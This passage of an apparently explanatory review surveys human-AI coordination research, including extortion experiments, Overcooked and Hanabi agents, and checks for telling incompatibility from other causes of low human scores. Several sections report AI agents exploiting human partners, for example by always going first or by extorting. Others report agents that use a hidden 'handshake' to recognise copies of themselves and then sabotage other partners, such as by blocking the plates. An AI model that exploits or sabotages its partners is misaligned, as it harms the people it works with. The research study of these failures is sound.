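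Experiments in which people tried to extort each other also suggest that whether extortion works depends on the structure of the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to get more than their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

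Unequal power can make refusal harder. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some people had a stronger position than their partners. Some of them used it to exploit their partners through extortion, earning 27.1 cents a round while their partners earned 16.1. When the stronger player did not extort, both players earned 22.1 cents. The players chose whether to extort, so extortioners and non-extortioners may also have differed in other ways.

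Refusal can also end exploitation by getting the exploiter to change, though this doesn't always work, even when the exploiter is human. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners withheld cooperation, although they were earning less than generous players. Extortion was profitable only because they could also win a €10 bonus.

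An agent with a fixed policy, such as the one that always goes first in the crossing game, cannot change during a game. It can keep exploiting a person until a designer retrains it or the person finds another partner or plays alone.

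## Does a low human reward show that a policy is incompatible with people?

A low human reward does not by itself show that a policy is incompatible with people. People also score badly because they are new to a game, because they start in a worse position, because the game is zero-sum, or because they want something the points don't measure. A low score is much better evidence if the same people do well with a different partner. Even then, the policy may not be exploiting them. In *Overcooked*, self-play agents do badly with people but cannot gain at their expense, because both cooks get the same reward.

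### Bad partners that gain nothing

Self-play agents tend to cook rigidly. One of the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues used is a ring, in which both cooks have to circulate in the same direction. People had no preference, but the self-play agents usually relied on one direction for any given part of the task. They would keep running into a person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and would wait for their human partner to deliver its soup while the partner filled the other.

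Carroll and colleagues had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, one in a small population of agents, and one with a model that imitated recorded human games. The third earned significantly more with people than either of the others, and in some kitchens it also earned more than two people playing together. Each agent played with different people, though, so a few weak players in one group could have affected the comparison.

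Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this problem. Each of their 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by every method in the study. Participants earned 10 cents per dish, for an average bonus of $6.74, or a little over three dishes per game.

Their own method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting point. It saves a copy of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, then freezes all 96 copies. It then trains a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole pool. Because the frozen partners cannot adapt, the new agent has to learn to adapt to them.

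Teams of a person and this agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each).

When the agent trained without untrained and half-trained copies as partners, its deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 in a longer game, and its deliveries with completely untrained partners fell from 8.6 to 1.0. It also did much worse with people. Some of what looks like a clash of conventions may therefore be a failure to cope with slow or clumsy partners, whom an agent rarely plays with late in self-play.

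It is unclear whether training needs human data. Strouse and colleagues did better without it, but *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found it highly effective in tests with people, especially in a more complex kitchen. The paper's method learns to generate many different partners, and it improved results whether the examples it learned from came from people or programs.

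### Hanabi with human proxies

Some recent studies, such as the 2026 crossing experiment by Yang and colleagues, still use live partners. But tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies for the card game Hanabi so that researchers could test agents with the same partners.

Hanabi is a common-payoff game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about which cards to play. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. Programs can average 24.61 in self-play, often with hints that work like a private code.

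Dizdarević and colleagues built the two-player proxies by training networks to imitate human play in 101,096 games from a website. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. On games held back from training, the proxies' most probable move matched the person's 63% of the time.

Other agents then played 1,000 games each with the proxies. Those that used human data had only 1,858 games to learn from.

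| Agent | Used human data | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which discourages private codes | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation model | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation only | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 when paired with each other, but more than 12 points less when paired with a self-play agent. But the best agent also trained without human data, so an agent can work well with human-like partners without having learned from people.

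The self-play score comes from a single training run, and Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with people. The proxies imitate games by players who follow a shared set of written conventions, so somebody who had learned Hanabi at home would probably do badly with the proxies too. A policy can be incompatible with one group of people and work well with another.

### Low scores without an incompatible agent

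Two people can do badly together with no agent in the game. When Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people to train their human models, they discarded pairs that earned less than roughly what one person could earn alone. If one of the players had been an agent, a researcher might have blamed it for the low reward.

A disadvantaged role can also lower a person's reward. In the bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues, people in the second role scored much less than people in the first, whether their partner was GPT-5.4 or another person.

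In a zero-sum or fixed-total game, a low human reward may simply mean that the agent played well, as in the Diplomacy tournament.

People may also value points differently from how the game scores them. Prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated players of this kind. These players valued an outcome x points above the reference point at x^0.88 and one x points below it at −2.25 × x^0.88. Their opponents were ordinary learning programs that maximised their average reward.

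One game was based on the choice between opera and football, with 3 points for the player who gets their favourite event, 2 for the one who goes along, and 0 for both if they split up. In some versions, the simulated human learned to go along with the program's choice 90% of the time and went to its own favourite event alone the other 10%. It therefore averaged about 1.8 points and the program about 2.7. Two players who take turns average 2.5 each, so by comparison this result fits the definition of exploitation.

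The simulated human would have earned 2 by giving in every time, so part of its loss came from how it valued points. Waldner and colleagues explain that when both options are far above the reference point, the difference between them seems small, so the player does not reliably choose the better one.

Waldner and colleagues also simulated humans who knew the payoffs from the start and never gave up their favourite event. These players got that event with every learning program, but two of them paired together earned nothing. In Chicken and in a zero-sum coin-matching game, the programs had no clear advantage over the simulated humans that learned. The study had no real participants, and Waldner and colleagues do not present it as a prediction of how people will behave.

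### Goals the score leaves out

A person may score badly because they are not trying to score well. Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of their main analysis. Some were incomplete, but in many the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these people were testing what would make the agent fail. With the uncooperative games included, the agent trained with a human model still did better than the self-play agent, but the difference was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

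In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a kitchen to study such goals. It accepts onion soup and tomato soup, but tomato soup takes more walking. All the self-play partners they trained for fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup. The final agent therefore ignored a partner who was collecting tomatoes, and spoiled the soup by adding onions.

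The proposed remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a secret reward, with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each partner learns to maximise its weighted total. After removing partners that behave alike, the method trains the final agent on the normal score with a mixture of the remaining partners and ordinary ones.

The two agents then played with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The agent from fictitious co-play averaged 15.6 points, while the one from hidden-utility self-play averaged 277.9. People who preferred onions scored about 340 with either agent. The preference for tomatoes therefore lowered the score by roughly 60 points, and the first agent's failure to go along with it lowered the score by roughly another 260, although this split is only approximate because it compares a script with people.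 A hidden goal can therefore explain part of a low score while the agent's policy is still responsible for the rest.

Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed strategy is reasonable to follow under some hidden reward. For example, a player whose hidden reward is always zero has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. A researcher therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether somebody made a mistake or wanted something else.

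The 60 volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as highly as possible. In the free games, they clearly preferred the agent from hidden-utility self-play. In the scored games, that agent earned 383 points in one of the complex kitchens, compared with 317 to 324 for the other three. In two of the simpler kitchens, all four agents scored about the same.

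Yu and colleagues note that people told to aim for a high score may adapt to the agent. A policy can therefore be incompatible with people even when the human reward is good, because the person is making all the adjustments.

### Agents that sabotage their partners

Researchers sometimes deliberately train agents to lower a partner's reward. They do this to build a pool of training partners with different conventions, which can prepare an agent to play with many kinds of people. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for partners that score well with their own copies and badly with the rest of the pool. Two agents that score badly together may have different conventions, while any differences between agents that score well together probably don't matter.

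But an agent can also get a low score with others by sabotaging the game. Sarkar and colleagues describe agents that use a "handshake" to recognise copies of themselves. For example, an agent might begin by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy would pick it up, so if the plate stays there, the partner is not a copy and the agent starts to obstruct them. The score is then low even though the two may have compatible ways of cooking.

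One solution is to start some training games with a random mixture of moves from games with copies of the agent and games with other partners. At some point, without being told, the agent starts playing with a copy and earns reward for doing well. It can therefore no longer treat a failed handshake as a sign that it should sabotage the game.

Sarkar and colleagues' method did not work in tests by Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In a cramped kitchen, agents trained with it averaged 220 points with copies of themselves and 2 points with each other. They stood in front of the plates so that their partner could not serve any soup.

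Lauffer and colleagues instead require every agent to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to at least one policy a partner could have. Suppose two players each get a point if they both choose left or both choose right, and nothing if they differ. One of them can also press a button that takes a point from both players. An agent trained only to lower its partner's score will press the button. A rational agent won't, because pressing the button is never the best reply to any partner's policy. It can still choose right when its partner chooses left, because right is the best reply to a partner who chooses right. The partner can learn from this not to rely on left.

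To apply this rule in a complex game, the researchers give each agent a practice partner, called a manipulator. The agent trains only to earn points for itself with the manipulator. The manipulator chooses how to play so that the agent learns habits that lead to low scores with the other agents. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. In the cramped kitchen, agents trained this way averaged 240 points both with copies of themselves and with each other, so the earlier agents' low scores had come from sabotage.

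The rule as written has a gap. An agent that cooperates with its copies and sabotages anyone who fails the handshake can still be a best reply to a copy, because the sabotage never happens when they play together. The training method gives better protection than the rule, since the agents never earn reward for lowering a partner's score. They also play some games with the other agents, where they are again rewarded for their own points.

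Excluding sabotage let Lauffer and colleagues look for real weaknesses. They found a partner that reduced a self-play agent's score in the cramped kitchen from 240 to 4.6. The agent relied on both cooks moving round each other clockwise, but this partner went anticlockwise. All the partners in these tests were programs.

Rational agents can still exploit people. Always going first at the crossing is the best reply to a person who always yields, so the rule allows it. The rule excludes harm that an agent could do only by lowering its own reward.

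### Checks that would make the inference sound

A low human score is stronger evidence of incompatibility when people rarely score badly with compatible partners. Suppose people score badly in 60% of games with an incompatible partner, but also in 40% of games with a compatible one, because many of them are beginners. After one low score, someone who had thought the two kinds of partner equally likely should be only 60% confident that the partner is incompatible. If a better experiment reduced the 40% to 10%, the same score would justify about 86% confidence.

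Each of these checks removes a different reason for a low score.

| Check | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Have the same person play with different partners, in the same seats | The person is a weak player or has a poor seat |
| Compare the agent with an equally strong one trained to stay close to human play | The agent is simply the better player |
| Let people practise | The game or the partner is unfamiliar |
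| Test several self-play runs | One run happened to learn an unusual convention |
| Ask participants what they wanted | The person had a goal that the score leaves out |
| Examine what the agent earned reward for in training | The agent learned to sabotage its partners |

For the first check, a person's score can be treated as the sum of their skill, the advantage of their seat, and their fit with their partner. Subtracting their score with one partner from their score with another cancels skill and seat advantage. The order of partners should be random, because people improve as they play. The subtraction is imperfect because a beginner may lose more points than an expert when paired with an agent that has trained only with skilled partners.

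Two crossing agents show why the second comparison needs agents of equal strength. One uses the head-start rule that people use, and the other uses the seat-one rule. The two do equally well with copies of themselves, but only the first does as well with people. Neither agent is stronger, so the difference with people must come from their conventions. Diplodocus and DORA would not be a fair comparison, because DORA also played worse.

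Practice can hide a real problem with a policy as well as clear up an apparent one. A person who learns to yield to an agent that always goes first recovers most of their original loss, but still earns less than they would by taking turns with another person. A study should therefore report scores from both the first and last rounds.

A single training run is enough to show that one agent is incompatible with people, but not that self-play caused the incompatibility. If self-play agents are equally likely to learn to drive on the left or the right, one agent has a one-in-two chance of learning the wrong side, while five independently trained agents would all learn it only once in 32 times. The training settings should vary too. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, Lauffer and colleagues found that self-play agents often worked well with others trained at the same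 level of randomness, but not at all with those trained at a different level.

Asking participants which partners they prefer can also reveal differences that don't show up in the score. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred agents trained on a human model to agents from a jointly trained population, even though they delivered about as many dishes with both. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way."
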